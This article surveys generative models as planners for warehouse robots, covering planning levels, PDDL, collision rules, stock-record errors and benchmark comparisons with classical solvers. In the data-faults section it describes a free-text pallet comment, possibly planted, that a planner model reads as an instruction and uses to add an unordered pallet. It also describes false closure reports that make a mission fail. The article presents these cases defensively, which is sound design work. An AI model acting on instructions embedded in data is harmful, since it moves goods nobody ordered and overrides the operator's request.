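# Generative models as planners for warehouse robots and logistics

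## How a robot warehouse is planned and where generative models come in

A robot warehouse is a storage or sorting building in which mobile robots carry much of the stock that people once fetched on foot or by forklift. *Late Autumn* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists different types of these robots: drive units that bring whole shelves to a human picker, robots that run cases through multi-level aisles, robots on a grid above stacked bins, tote robots that climb racks, and robots that work alongside people. Amazon had hundreds of thousands of robots in its warehouses by 2025, according to its paper *DEEPFLEET* (2025).

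For most of the industry's history, the software directing these robots consisted of databases, search programs and hand-written rules. Researchers and companies are now trying large generative models for some of the same jobs. These models are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text, images or recorded movements and produce new text or movements in response to an input. A generative planner is a generative model that produces, or helps produce, the plan that robots carry out.

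### From customer order to robot movement

An order passes through four levels of decision before a robot moves. The top level is the warehouse management system, which holds the site's records of stock and orders and the rules for processing them. According to Parcel Industry's *Understanding the Complex Landscape of WMS WCS and WES Warehouse Solutions*, it tracks inventory inside the building and directs receiving, storing, picking, packing and shipping. It decides which orders to fill, from which stock and for which truck, and those decisions tend to hold for hours. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2007), in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, give the example of an online bookseller that queues several hours of orders and computes the best way to batch them.

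Many sites also run a warehouse execution system. Robotics 24/7's *Warehouse Execution Systems for Warehouse Automation and More* places it between the management system and the software that controls conveyors and sorters. It was originally meant to release work to the floor more nimbly than in big batches. MHI's *Warehouse Software* notes that the boundaries between these products have blurred, so a product's label doesn't reliably show which decisions it makes.

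The next level down is the mission plan, which specifies what moves, from where to where, in what order and by which robot. *SOAR* (2026), which deals with warehouses where robots bring shelves to people, splits this plan into two decisions. Software has to allocate each order to a workstation and to shelves that hold the right items, and schedule robots to fetch, deliver and return those shelves.

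Wurman and his co-authors describe how Kiva Systems, where they worked, planned robot warehouses without generative models. The company's first permanent robot installation opened in the summer of 2006. A central program, the Job Manager, assigned orders, shelves and robots using heuristics, rules of thumb that scored each option by its cost to the warehouse owner. A shelf's score, for instance, combined its distance with the number of needed products it held. The company had considered treating the whole building as one optimisation problem but thought it impractical, because there could be tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of bin choices, customers kept re-ranking jobs to match truck schedules, and people took unpredictable amounts of time to pick. A busy station received a new shelf face every six seconds. Other sites use integer-programming tools, which search for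 the best assignment that satisfies a set of numerical constraints. Mission decisions generally have to be made every few seconds or minutes.

The next level down is the path plan, the timed routes that let robots carry out the mission plan without colliding. Kiva's robots used A*, a textbook search algorithm that extends whichever partial route looks shortest, counting the distance so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Planners at this level have very little time. Tang and colleagues, who modelled the floor of an existing automated warehouse, gave their planner one second per call and had it replan after every pickup or delivery.

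Motion control runs on the robot many times a second. It works out where the robot is, sets its speed and steering to follow the route, and brakes for obstacles. Conventional control software did this job before generative models and mostly still does.

Planning is split into levels because different details matter at different ranges. As *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) explains, exact vehicle dynamics are central to the next few moments of driving but unlikely to affect a long-range plan, so the upper levels can leave them out. An upper level can therefore supply only a nominal plan, and the levels below have to handle the details it left out.

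A second drawback, which matters more once a generative model enters the chain, is that each level passes down very little information. In Kiva's system, the Job Manager might assign robot X to take shelf Y to station Z. The station then sent robot X a request for the shelf. It had no record of the shelf's location, so the robot's own program looked that up. This keeps the software manageable, but a mistaken mission looks like any other by the time it reaches the robot.

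VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) sets out how the handover to the robot can work. It is version 3.0.0 of VDA 5050, a voluntary protocol from the German car industry's association and the machinery makers' association VDMA. A central program, the fleet control, assigns orders, manages charging, directs traffic and clears deadlocks, in which robots block one another and none can move. The robot locates itself, drives and performs actions. It reports its state at least every 30 seconds and whenever something relevant changes. The protocol does not cover how the fleet control should route robots or clear deadlocks, so suppliers use their own planners for this.

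Fleet control can send a route in two parts. The "base" is the stretch the robot may drive now, and the "horizon" is the intended continuation, which fleet control can still change. It cannot change the base, because wireless messages get lost and it has to assume that the robot has already driven that stretch. Replanning, which means changing the plan during execution when the world differs from what the plan assumed, is therefore limited to the horizon. The base can only be cancelled, and VDA considers the cancel command unreliable too. Releasing more of the route at once therefore leaves less of the plan open to change.

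### What counts as a plan

In planning research, a state is a description of the relevant facts at one moment, such as "robot 1 is in cell A and cell B is empty". An action changes the state. Its precondition is what must be true before the action can happen, and its effect is what the action makes true or false. The goal is a condition the final state must meet. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's precondition holds when that action is taken and the final state meets the goal. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan is shorter by the chosen measure, such as steps, metres or minutes.

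The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain that a PDDL problem has two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the relations they can stand in and the available actions. The task file names the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. A "move" action for a warehouse robot could look like this:

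```
(:action move
  :parameters   (?r - robot ?from ?to - cell)
  :precondition (and (at ?r ?from)
                     (linked ?from ?to)
                     (empty ?to))
  :effect       (and (at ?r ?to)
                     (not (at ?r ?from))
                     (empty ?from)
                     (not (empty ?to))))
```

The words with question marks are blanks for the planner to fill in. Before the move, the robot must be in the starting cell, the two cells must connect, and the destination must be empty. Afterwards the robot is in the new cell and the old one is free. A classical planner is a program that reads the two files and searches for a sequence of such actions that reaches the goal. A validator can then replay the sequence and reject it at the first precondition that fails.

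This action contains nothing about time or battery charge. PDDL has extensions for both, but someone has to use them and supply the numbers. More importantly, a validator checks a plan only against the files. If the task file puts two pallets in a slot that has room for one, and no rule limits capacity, a planner can return a plan that moves both pallets and a validator will pass it, even though the real slot may contain only one.

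### Two rules for sharing the floor

The "move" action prevents collisions only because classical planning moves one robot at a time. On a real floor a hundred robots may move at once, and that problem has its own name, multi-agent path finding (MAPF). The map becomes a graph of cells and links, each robot has a start and usually a goal, and at each time step a robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Write x<sub>i</sub>(t) for the cell of robot i at step t. For any two different robots i and j, and at every step, the routes must obey two rules:

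- No two robots in one cell: x<sub>i</sub>(t) ≠ x<sub>j</sub>(t).
- No two robots swapping cells: x<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = x<sub>j</sub>(t) and x<sub>j</sub>(t+1) = x<sub>i</sub>(t) must never both hold.

*Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of the field, defines a collision this way. The swap rule is needed because two robots facing each other in a narrow aisle could otherwise trade places between one step and the next. They would crash even though the plan never puts them in the same cell at the same step.

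Some formulations are stricter. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019), by Stern and colleagues, also describes a "following" conflict, in which a robot enters a cell that another robot occupied one step earlier. Many planners allow this, but an engineer might well want to forbid it on a floor where the robot in front may brake late. A claim that a set of routes is collision-free therefore means little unless it states which conflicts the check covered.

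Finding an optimal MAPF solution is NP-hard, so the computing time of exact methods can rise steeply as the fleet grows. Large fleets therefore rely on fast planners that accept somewhat longer routes. Tang and colleagues note that such planners can plan for hundreds of robots in milliseconds.

### The kinds of generative model and their jobs

Language models take in text and produce text, such as a list of instructions, a PDDL file or a program. Their appeal is clearest at the top of the chain, where a request arrives as an ordinary sentence that a classical planner cannot parse.

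Evidence on whether generative models can also do the planning has changed quickly. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks in eight PDDL domains, gave them to language models without any tools, and checked every plan with a validator. GPT-3.5 solved none. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best of three classical planners, which had up to 30 minutes per task. This strong result applies only partly to warehouses. In the Transport domain, probably the closest of the eight to warehouse work, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 of 45 tasks and the best classical planner solved 33. Any valid plan counted, however long, and the tests left out deadlines and numerical quantities such as charge. The classical planners typically needed seconds on a single processor core, while the language models needed clusters of graphics processors. Such a model seems unlikely to finish within the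 one second available to a path planner.

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Such a model could compare a photo of a storage slot with the stock record for that slot. *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners that take text, visual and audio input, but the robots it covers work in homes.

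Vision-language-action models, such as RT-2, π0 and Helix, output robot motions. *DEEPFLEET* describes this generation of robot foundation models as still focused mainly on handling objects or on systems with few robots. In a warehouse, they would most naturally supply a skill, a named action that a robot can already perform, such as picking a case. So far they contribute little to deciding which pallet should go first.

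Sequence models trained on fleet data, such as Amazon's DeepFleet, learn from logs of robot positions, goals and loads to predict what the robots will do next, and they don't need language to do this.

A generative model can take any of these roles in the chain:

- Writing the plan: the model turns the request, the stock record and the map into steps for the robots.
- Stating the problem for a solver: the model writes the goal and constraints in a formal language, and a solver computes the plan.
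- Forecasting traffic: the model predicts where robots will hold one another up, and other software acts on the prediction.
- Writing planner code: the model edits the program that does the planning, and engineers review the edits.
- Advising a manager: the model suggests and a person decides, as with Amazon's Project Eluna.

A generative model's role determines how many safeguards there are between its mistakes and a moving robot. Tang and colleagues had language-model agents rewrite an ordinary warehouse planner, and throughput (tasks completed per unit of time) rose by 22–60% in simulation. The agents finished before the planner ran, so no language model took part in the planning itself, and the simulator checked every joint move against both collision rules. A bad edit could slow the warehouse down, but it could not cause a collision in an executed plan as long as that check stayed in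 place. A model that writes the plan directly lacks this protection unless developers add it.

### Two pallets before 14:00

A small request can involve every level of planning. For example, at 13:30 an operator types that two pallets must go from aisle 4 to dock 2 before a truck leaves at 14:00. Three robots are available, but one has 15% charge. One exit of aisle 4 is closed. The stock record shows both pallets in a slot that holds only one.

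The warehouse management system has to identify which two pallets the operator means and where they are. Its record must be wrong, because it lists two pallets in a slot with capacity for one. Someone may have scanned a single pallet twice, the second pallet may be in a neighbouring slot, or the slot may hold two and the capacity entry may be wrong. The request doesn't indicate which explanation is correct. Somebody also has to decide whether the truck should leave with one pallet if the other isn't found.

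The mission plan has to choose the robots and the order of work, and it has to use the right deadline. The truck leaves at 14:00, so the pallets must reach the dock early enough to be loaded by then. For illustration, suppose a robot takes 4 minutes to reach the slot, whether from its current position or from the dock, and 6 minutes to carry a pallet to dock 2, where staff take 5 minutes to load each one.

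| Mission plan | Second pallet reaches dock 2 | Both pallets aboard | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot makes two trips | 13:50 | 13:55 | 5 minutes |
| Two robots make one trip each, the second 3 minutes behind | 13:43 | 13:50 | 10 minutes |

If the operator first sends a colleague to check the slot and that takes 5 minutes, the one-robot plan has no time to spare, while the two-robot plan still has 5 minutes. It might be better to send the robots towards the aisle while the colleague checks, since at least one pallet is probably there.

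The mission planner also decides whether to use the robot with 15% charge. That robot needs enough energy to complete the trip with a load and then reach a charger, which the percentage alone doesn't show. With two other robots free, leaving it out has no downside unless one of them fails. The planner should not rely on the protocol to exclude it, because VDA classes a low battery as an "urgent" error, and a robot with an urgent error can still accept new orders.

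The path plan has to treat aisle 4 as a dead end because its exit is closed. If the aisle is one robot wide, the swap rule requires the second robot to wait outside until the first has come out with its pallet, which accounts for the 3 minutes in the table. If nobody has marked the exit as closed on the map, the path planner may well route a loaded robot straight to it.

Motion control has to drive each robot to its pallet, lift the pallet and carry it out, stopping for anything in the way. That could include the second pallet, if someone left it on the floor in front of the slot. If the second robot finds the slot empty, VDA's protocol classes the failed pick as a "critical" error. The robot stops because it cannot continue its order, but it can take a new one. On the timings above, this would happen at about 13:37, leaving someone 12 minutes to find the other pallet and get a robot to it.

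## Preparing operational data for the planner

The two-pallet request leaves out most of what a planner needs. The operator supplies the pallets, the dock and the deadline, and software has to collect the rest from systems that different companies built for different purposes. NVIDIA's *Multi-Agent Warehouse AI Command Layer Enables Operational Excellence and Supply Chain Intelligence*, which describes language-model agents running on top of existing warehouse software, lists where this information is usually kept. Procedures, safety sheets and manuals are in PDFs. Stock, staffing, maintenance and incidents each have their own database. Robots, conveyors and charging stations stream telemetry, and staff keep the rest in shift notes or in their heads. NVIDIA is promoting a remedy, so it may overstate how badly this works, but the list seems fair.

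A state record gathers these facts in one place and gives each a source and a time. For the request typed at 13:30, it could look like this, with names and values invented where the example didn't already fix them:

| Field | Value | Source | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Move pallets P-201 and P-202 from aisle 4 to dock 2 | Operator's terminal | 13:30:00 |
| Truck departure | 14:00 local time | Dock schedule | 12:45:00 |
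| Location of P-201 | Slot A4-07 | Stock record, last scan | 09:12:40 |
| Location of P-202 | Slot A4-07 | Stock record, last scan | 11:47:10 |
| Capacity of A4-07 | 1 pallet | Storage layout | 3 March |
| Robot R1 | Cell (12, 4), no load, 80% charge | Robot's status message | 13:29:58 |
| Robot R2 | Cell (15, 9), no load, 64% charge | Robot's status message | 13:29:51 |
| Robot R3 | Cell (3, 2), no load, 15% charge | Robot's status message | 13:29:40 |
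| East exit of aisle 4 | Closed | Supervisor's closure log | 13:10:00 |
| Loading time at dock 2 | 5 minutes per pallet | Standing procedure, version 8 | 2 June |

The last column should hold the time when a person or device last observed the fact. Many databases instead store the time when a program last wrote the row, so an overnight copy between two systems can put this morning's time on a location that nobody has checked for a week. The record also needs a way to mark a value as unknown, since a model may well fill a blank with something plausible.

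### Prompt, tools or documents

The simplest way to supply all this is to paste it into the prompt, the text the model is given before it answers. The model then needs no further look-ups, and engineers can save an exact copy of its input. But the data starts to go out of date as soon as the model begins to write, and a large site has far more slots and robots than the request concerns, so somebody has to decide in advance what to leave out. If they leave out the closure log, the planner will have no information about the closed exit.

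A model may not notice faults in the data in its prompt. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 53 data-analysis tasks on real tables of up to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments), with faults planted in at most a tenth of the rows. The faults included missing entries, impossible values, mixed formats and columns that contradicted each other. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could run code, answered every question correctly on the clean tables but only about 41% on the faulty ones. The models were particularly weak at handling contradictions between fields, which is worrying here because two pallets recorded in a one-pallet slot is that kind of fault. Newer models have probably improved, and these weren't warehouse tables, but a developer who tests a planner only on clean data will learn very little about how it handles faulty data.

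The alternative is to let the model query live systems through approved tools, which are functions written by engineers, such as one that returns a robot's latest position. This provides fresher data and keeps the prompt short, but each call adds a delay while the model writes the request, waits and reads the reply. The model may also miss data it needs because it fails to request it.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models judge when to repeat a tool call. The researchers built 1,864 conversations in which an assistant had already looked something up, then varied how much time passed before the user's last question. Human annotators decided whether the assistant should reuse the earlier result or call the tool again, and the researchers kept only the cases where the annotators were reasonably sure. The score averages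 the results for "reuse" cases and "call again" cases, so guessing scores 50%. Without time stamps, the models scored about that. With a time stamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little, while further training on such cases looked more promising.

These were conversations with office-style assistants, and dispatching robots might be easier or harder. *ChronoState* (2026) notes the same failure in sensing and autonomous systems, and experiments with feeding elapsed time to the model through a channel separate from the prompt. A simpler option for a warehouse is to have ordinary code fetch positions and closures before every plan, whether or not the model generates a request for them.

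Standing procedures are mostly written as prose, which suits a third method, retrieval. Software searches a document library for passages that resemble the request and adds the best matches to the prompt. The search is quick, but it can miss the rule for dock loading if the manual calls it "outbound staging", or return last year's version alongside the current one. Version numbers and expiry dates help filter out old versions. To avoid missing the few rules that always apply, such as load limits, it's safer to attach them to every prompt without a search.

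NVIDIA's design combines the methods. Telemetry goes into a time-series database, documents go into a search index, and a router picks between them for each question. A cache of recent answers keeps replies under a second, but a robot's position may have changed since it was cached, so a cached value should keep the time of the original observation. For scanned paperwork, a model scores how well the software extracted the text, and documents with low scores go to a person or back for reprocessing. This description of how such a system can fit together isn't evidence that a warehouse runs better with one.

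### The planning agent at JD.com

*Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Chinese retailer JD.com's Supply Chain Planning Agent, which draws up sales and replenishment plans, and reports some operating results. The system plans at a much higher level than robot missions, but it has to solve the same data problem.

The worked example is a request for the computer department's November sales plan. The software retrieves the department's standard procedure and adds it to the prompt. A language model then turns the request and the procedure into a list of tasks. For each task, one agent writes and runs a database query, and another writes analysis code in small steps that each filter, transform, group or sort the data. The small steps make it easier for a person to find the step that went wrong. The result goes back into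 the prompt, the model revises the task list, and the cycle repeats until the list is empty. Once the plan is in use, another agent compares daily sales with the plan and suggests corrections.

The example also contains an apparently unintended error. Its query covers the last 730 days, which can include at most two complete Novembers, but the analysis that follows reports stable growth in November sales "over the past several years". The researchers may have simplified the query for print. Checking that the query ran without errors would not reveal this mismatch, and most readers would miss it too.

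Qi and colleagues report that weekly data processing and analysis took about 40% less time, that the share of plans deviating by less than 5% rose by 22%, and that the stock fulfilment rate rose by 2–3%. They give no control group or study period, and don't make clear whether the 22% is relative or in percentage points. Demand, staffing or the forecasting tools could have changed over the same period. They call late, noisy and missing data a central difficulty, but don't measure how often the agent fetched a wrong or outdated figure, which would have been the most useful number for anyone building a robot planner.

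### How often stock records are wrong

The accuracy of the stock records themselves has been measured much better, mostly in shops. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. The average gap between recorded and actual stock was five units per product, or 35% of the average quantity on the shelf, according to Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*.

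Rekik and colleagues repeated the exercise in 11 British grocery stores. An outside firm counted the stock, and the researchers compared about 140,000 counts with the records from just before each count. Of those records, 39.4% overstated the stock and 25.3% understated it, so 64.7% were wrong. Errors were larger for perishables and for products with more stock or more frequent deliveries, but most were small. Judging from the published distribution, about 77% of the records were within five units of the count.

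The reported rate of inaccurate inventory records depends heavily on what counts as an error. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025), in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, interviewed 25 retail executives and found no agreed measure, with some firms ignoring small gaps altogether. A gap of five cans on a supermarket shelf rarely matters, but in a slot that holds one pallet, a gap of one unit means a wasted trip for the robot.

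Warehouses may also differ from shops because, as Rekik and colleagues point out, they have no customers moving things around. The evidence from warehouses is more limited. In *Investigating the Effects of Daily Inventory Record Inaccuracy in Multichannel Retailing*, Kull, Barratt and colleagues (2013) counted 27 products at an American clothing retailer's distribution centre every morning for ten working days. Each product was stored separately for online and shop orders, giving 54 series of counts. The company had a modern warehouse management system and had counted everything two weeks earlier, yet the size of the error changed during the ten days in 46 of the series. Errors tended to jump suddenly and then hold steady. The sample is small and comes from a single building, but it suggests that a full count doesn't keep records right for long.

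Kull and colleagues also explain that when the record overstates stock, a picker eventually reaches an empty slot and somebody corrects the record, but nobody has a reason to check when the record understates it. A robot's failed pick can expose overstated stock in the same way, provided that it updates the stock record. If the failure is recorded only in the fleet software, the next plan may send another robot to the same empty slot.

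A planner that detects a conflict between records should flag it for a count and leave the records unchanged, because corrections can introduce errors. Rinehart, who studied a US government supply facility in 1960, traced about 80% of discrepancies to the procedures meant to correct them, as Rekik and colleagues recount.

More frequent counting may help. PYMNTS's *Physical AI Rewrites the Economics of the Backorder* (2026) reports that the health retailer GNC used to have several hundred items a day that its system listed but staff couldn't find. After drones began counting stock in its distribution centres, the figure fell to about 98. They now count nearly 31,000 locations a month in Indianapolis alone. These numbers come from the company and a drone-industry blog, and there was no comparison site, so other changes could account for part of the drop.

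### Faults that leave the plan looking sound

A wrong count is one of several data faults that can get a well-formed plan past a validator.

| Fault in the data | How it appears in the plan | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale position | R1 gets the job as the nearest robot, although it has since left the area | Age limit on each field |
| Wrong stock count | Two robots go to A4-07, which holds one pallet | Reconciliation with slot capacity, then a scan at the slot |
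| Conflicting identifiers | The pallets go to dock 2 of the building next door | One table of official names, with ambiguous matches rejected |
| Mixed units | An 800 kg pallet goes to a robot with a 500 kg limit, because the model took 800 to mean pounds | Conversion to one unit before the model reads the data |
| Missing closure | A loaded robot heads for the closed exit | A time-stamped closure list, required even when it is empty |
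| Note read as an instruction | The mission includes a third pallet that nobody ordered | Commands accepted only from the request field |

The age limit for each kind of data should depend on how quickly it changes. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot can cover 45 metres in the 30 seconds that the VDA protocol allows between status messages. A robot that loses its wireless connection sends nothing, and its last message stays in the database with nothing to mark it as outdated. Code should therefore reject old positions both when the model receives the data and just before the robots start. If the model takes 40 seconds to write a plan, a position that was 5 seconds old at the start is 45 seconds old at the end.

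Stock records need different treatment because their errors appear suddenly rather than building up over time. A scan from this morning could be wrong, and one from last month could be right. Reconciliation, or comparing sources that ought to agree, is more useful here. One line of code can compare the number of pallets in a slot with the slot's capacity. It will catch the conflict in the example every time, whereas a language model might miss it. Software can then send someone to look or ask the operator what to do.

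Closure data can omit a real closure or include a false one. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) models a warehouse as a grid in which the route planner uses only the cells it currently treats as passable. A missing closure leaves a blocked cell in that set, while a false closure removes a usable one, so the planner finds a longer route or none. The mission in that model succeeds only if every robot delivers, so a false report that cuts off one drop-off point is enough to make it fail. Software should therefore check who reported a closure before adding it and who cleared it before removing it. It should also check whether an empty list means that every aisle is open or that the closure system has crashed.

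Free-text notes are the hardest of these faults to deal with. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) formally describes how, when a language-model agent calls a tool, the software adds the tool's output to the text the model reads next. The model therefore receives the operator's request and a supplier's comment on a pallet as parts of the same text. Suppose the comment on pallet P-202 reads "always ship together with P-203". The supplier may have written it months ago for a different customer, or someone may have planted it. The model can treat the comment as part of the job, and every movement in the resulting plan will still be legal.

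Labelling the comment as data may help, but the label is also text, and the model can ignore it. A safer design uses a separate program, with no access to tools or robots, that reads the comment and passes the planner only a few fixed fields, such as "fragile: yes" or "hold for inspection: yes". Other code then compares the pallets in the plan with those in the original request and rejects the plan if they differ.

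The notes sometimes contain the only written warning, so they are useful to keep even though deleting them would be simpler. In the example, a comment that the driver can wait until 14:20 would help the planner a lot if it were true. The extraction program can pass it on as a proposed departure time, with "free text, unconfirmed" as its source, and the planner keeps using 14:00 as the departure time until the dock schedule changes.

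## Choosing whether the model or a solver writes the mission plan

The state record holds the facts a planner needs for the two-pallet job. A generative model could use them to write every step of the mission plan, or it could just translate the operator's sentence into a formal problem and leave the planning to a solver. Several designs fall between these two. Most date from 2022 to 2024, when models were much weaker, so their reported scores are more outdated than the designs themselves.

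### Five ways to divide the work

In the simplest design, the model reads the request and the state record and writes the whole plan, for example "R1 fetches P-201, then R2 enters the aisle once R1 is out and fetches P-202". Nobody has to describe the warehouse formally, and the model can handle requests that no programmer foresaw. But this design doesn't ensure that the robots can carry out the steps or finish before 14:00.

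SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, has the model pick one skill at a time. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, describe it as pairing a language model with value functions, which estimate how likely the robot is to succeed at each skill from its current position. The robot performs the skill with the highest product of two probabilities, and then the software scores all the skills again:

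score(skill) = P(skill is a sensible next step | request, steps so far) × P(robot completes skill | current state)

Suppose a robot is still outside aisle 4. The language model rates "pick up P-202" at 0.6 and "drive to A4-07" at 0.3. The robot has perhaps a 0.05 chance of picking up the pallet from there and a 0.95 chance of completing the drive. Multiplying the rating by the chance of success gives 0.03 for the pickup and 0.285 for the drive, so the robot drives. This method keeps a robot from attempting actions it is unlikely to complete, but it looks only one step ahead. Entering the aisle could score highly just as another robot needs to come out. La Malfa and colleagues mention a successor, SayCanPay, that adds a search over sequences of skills and their costs.

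Code as Policies, also from 2022, has the model write a program. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IMR-LLM*, explain that it generates Python code containing calls for perception and control, which the robot then runs directly. For the pallets, the code might look like this:

```
for pallet in ["P-201", "P-202"]:
    slot = find(pallet)
    if slot is None:
        ask_operator(pallet)
    else:
        robot = nearest_free_robot(slot, min_charge=30)
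        fetch(robot, pallet, slot, "dock 2")
```

A program can loop and branch, so this one handles a missing pallet without calling the model again, and an engineer can read it and test it in simulation. But it's easy to overlook that if `fetch` waits for the delivery before it returns, the second robot doesn't set off until the first has reached the dock. The second pallet then arrives at 13:50 instead of 13:43, and the program doesn't check either time against 14:00. Su and colleagues warn more generally that such code may suit a home but not a tightly constrained industrial site.

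In LLM+P (2023), the model translates the request into a PDDL task file, and a classical planner computes the steps. *Planning Anything with Rigor* (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2024) points out that a person still has to supply the domain file, which defines the allowed actions. This seems reasonable for a warehouse, where those actions change much less often than the requests.

In LLM-Modulo (2024), the model proposes a full plan and external checkers test it. One might check slot capacity, another battery charge and another the 14:00 departure. Any errors go back to the model, which revises the plan until it passes every check or the attempts run out. The system doesn't enforce a rule that has no checker, so a plan can pass every check and still be unsafe.

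Some of these ideas now appear in products built on embodied-reasoning models, which are vision-language models trained to interpret physical scenes. Google DeepMind released a pair of robotics models in September 2025. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 interprets the scene, breaks a request into steps and can call outside tools, while Gemini Robotics 1.5, a vision-language-action model, turns each step into movement. This design separates planning from skills, as SayCan did, but a developer can still choose whether the reasoning model writes the mission plan itself or calls a solver to write it.

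### What became of "language models can't plan"

Kambhampati and colleagues, who proposed LLM-Modulo, argued that language models could neither plan by themselves nor reliably check their own plans. Much of the evidence came from PlanBench, a benchmark of formal planning tasks. In its best-known task, Blocksworld, the model must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same problems but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words.

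In 2024, Hao and colleagues ran 602 tasks of each kind and counted the plans that used the fewest possible steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced such plans for 41.5% of the tasks with ordinary names and 0.8% of those with misleading names. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, produced them for 88.4% and 31.9%. Changing the names doesn't affect a classical planner, so the drop suggested that the models were relying on familiar wording rather than working out what each action did. The tasks were also small. According to Corrêa and colleagues, PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

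The 360 tasks in the newer study by Corrêa and colleagues were much harder, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt per task, and the researchers then repeated the test with all names replaced by random strings. The numbers below show how many tasks were solved with a valid plan. The last three rows are the classical planners, whose results don't depend on names.

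| Planner | All 360, normal names | All 360, random names | Transport (45), normal / random | Rovers (45), normal / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 30 / 34 | 16 / 15 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 27 / 21 | 14 / 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 16 / 9 | 9 / 5 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 33 / 33 | 31 / 31 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 32 / 32 | 28 / 28 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 33 / 33 | 34 / 34 |

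Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when random names replaced the original ones, whereas performance collapsed in older tests. But a problem with random names may still be familiar. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised Transport, Blocksworld, Floortile and Sokoban from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. It never recognised the other four domains, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks across them, so recognition can't fully explain the small drop.

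In Transport, where vehicles deliver packages across a network, Gemini solved 34 tasks when random strings replaced the meaningful names, compared with 30 on the normal version. It's hard to see why random strings would help, so the difference is probably variation between runs. If scores can vary by four tasks, Gemini's deficit of three against the best classical planner on the normal version is very weak evidence that the planner is better. The prompt also contained a worked example from Logistics, another delivery domain, which could have helped Gemini. Including one is fair, and a warehouse developer could do the same.

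The results are more discouraging in Rovers, a domain in which several planetary rovers have to move around, collect samples, take images and transmit data. LAMA solved 34 of the 45 tasks and Gemini solved 16, a gap too large to be due to chance. A site whose robots scan, lift, tow and recharge looks at least as much like Rovers as like Transport. However, the models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action, and much warehouse work is repetitive. In Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, all three frontier models in the table matched or beat every classical planner.

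The language models still need far more computing resources than the classical planners. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, while the classical planners had 8 GiB of ordinary memory each. Gemini sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single task with random names. That might be acceptable for one unusual request at a quiet time, but it's very hard to justify for a decision that recurs every few seconds across a fleet when a classical planner does the job.

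Language models also offer no guarantee that a plan is valid, or that they will find one if it exists. A classical planner that fails normally runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, but a language model can return a fluent plan with an impossible step. If a solver searches every possibility and finds no plan, the operator learns that the pallets can't reach the truck in time and can phone the driver. A language model's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. Hao and colleagues caution that many PDDL planners also use incomplete search by default, so a developer who wants this proof has to choose a solver that can provide it.

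The blanket claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date, at least for finding a valid plan for a formally described problem. The accompanying advice to check each plan with something other than the model still holds, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues also say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

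### What a solver adds

The strongest argument for solvers comes from problems in which a valid plan is easy to find and a good one isn't. Hao and colleagues, who work at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, built a framework that treats planning as constrained optimisation:

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0

For the pallets, x would hold the robot assigned to each pallet and its departure time, and f(x) could be the time when both pallets are aboard. The condition g(x) ≤ 0 would include the 14:00 departure, and h(x) = 0 would require each pallet to have exactly one robot.

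The language model identifies the goal, the decisions and the constraints, including those the request doesn't state. It then describes every variable in a structured form and writes code for Z3, a solver that finds values satisfying a set of logical and numerical conditions. Only Z3 chooses the values of the decision variables, x. After Z3 runs, the model reviews each stage and rewrites the first one it judges faulty, for up to five rounds.

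The researchers tested the framework on nine problems. MIT News' *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges* reports an 85% success rate against 39% for the best baseline, but the 39% looks like a mistake. In the paper, the framework found the optimal plan 83.7% of the time with GPT-4o and 86.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beating o1-preview by 37.6 and 40.7 percentage points. Those margins average about 39 points, but they put o1-preview's success rate at about 46%. The framework still found the optimal plan nearly twice as often as o1-preview.

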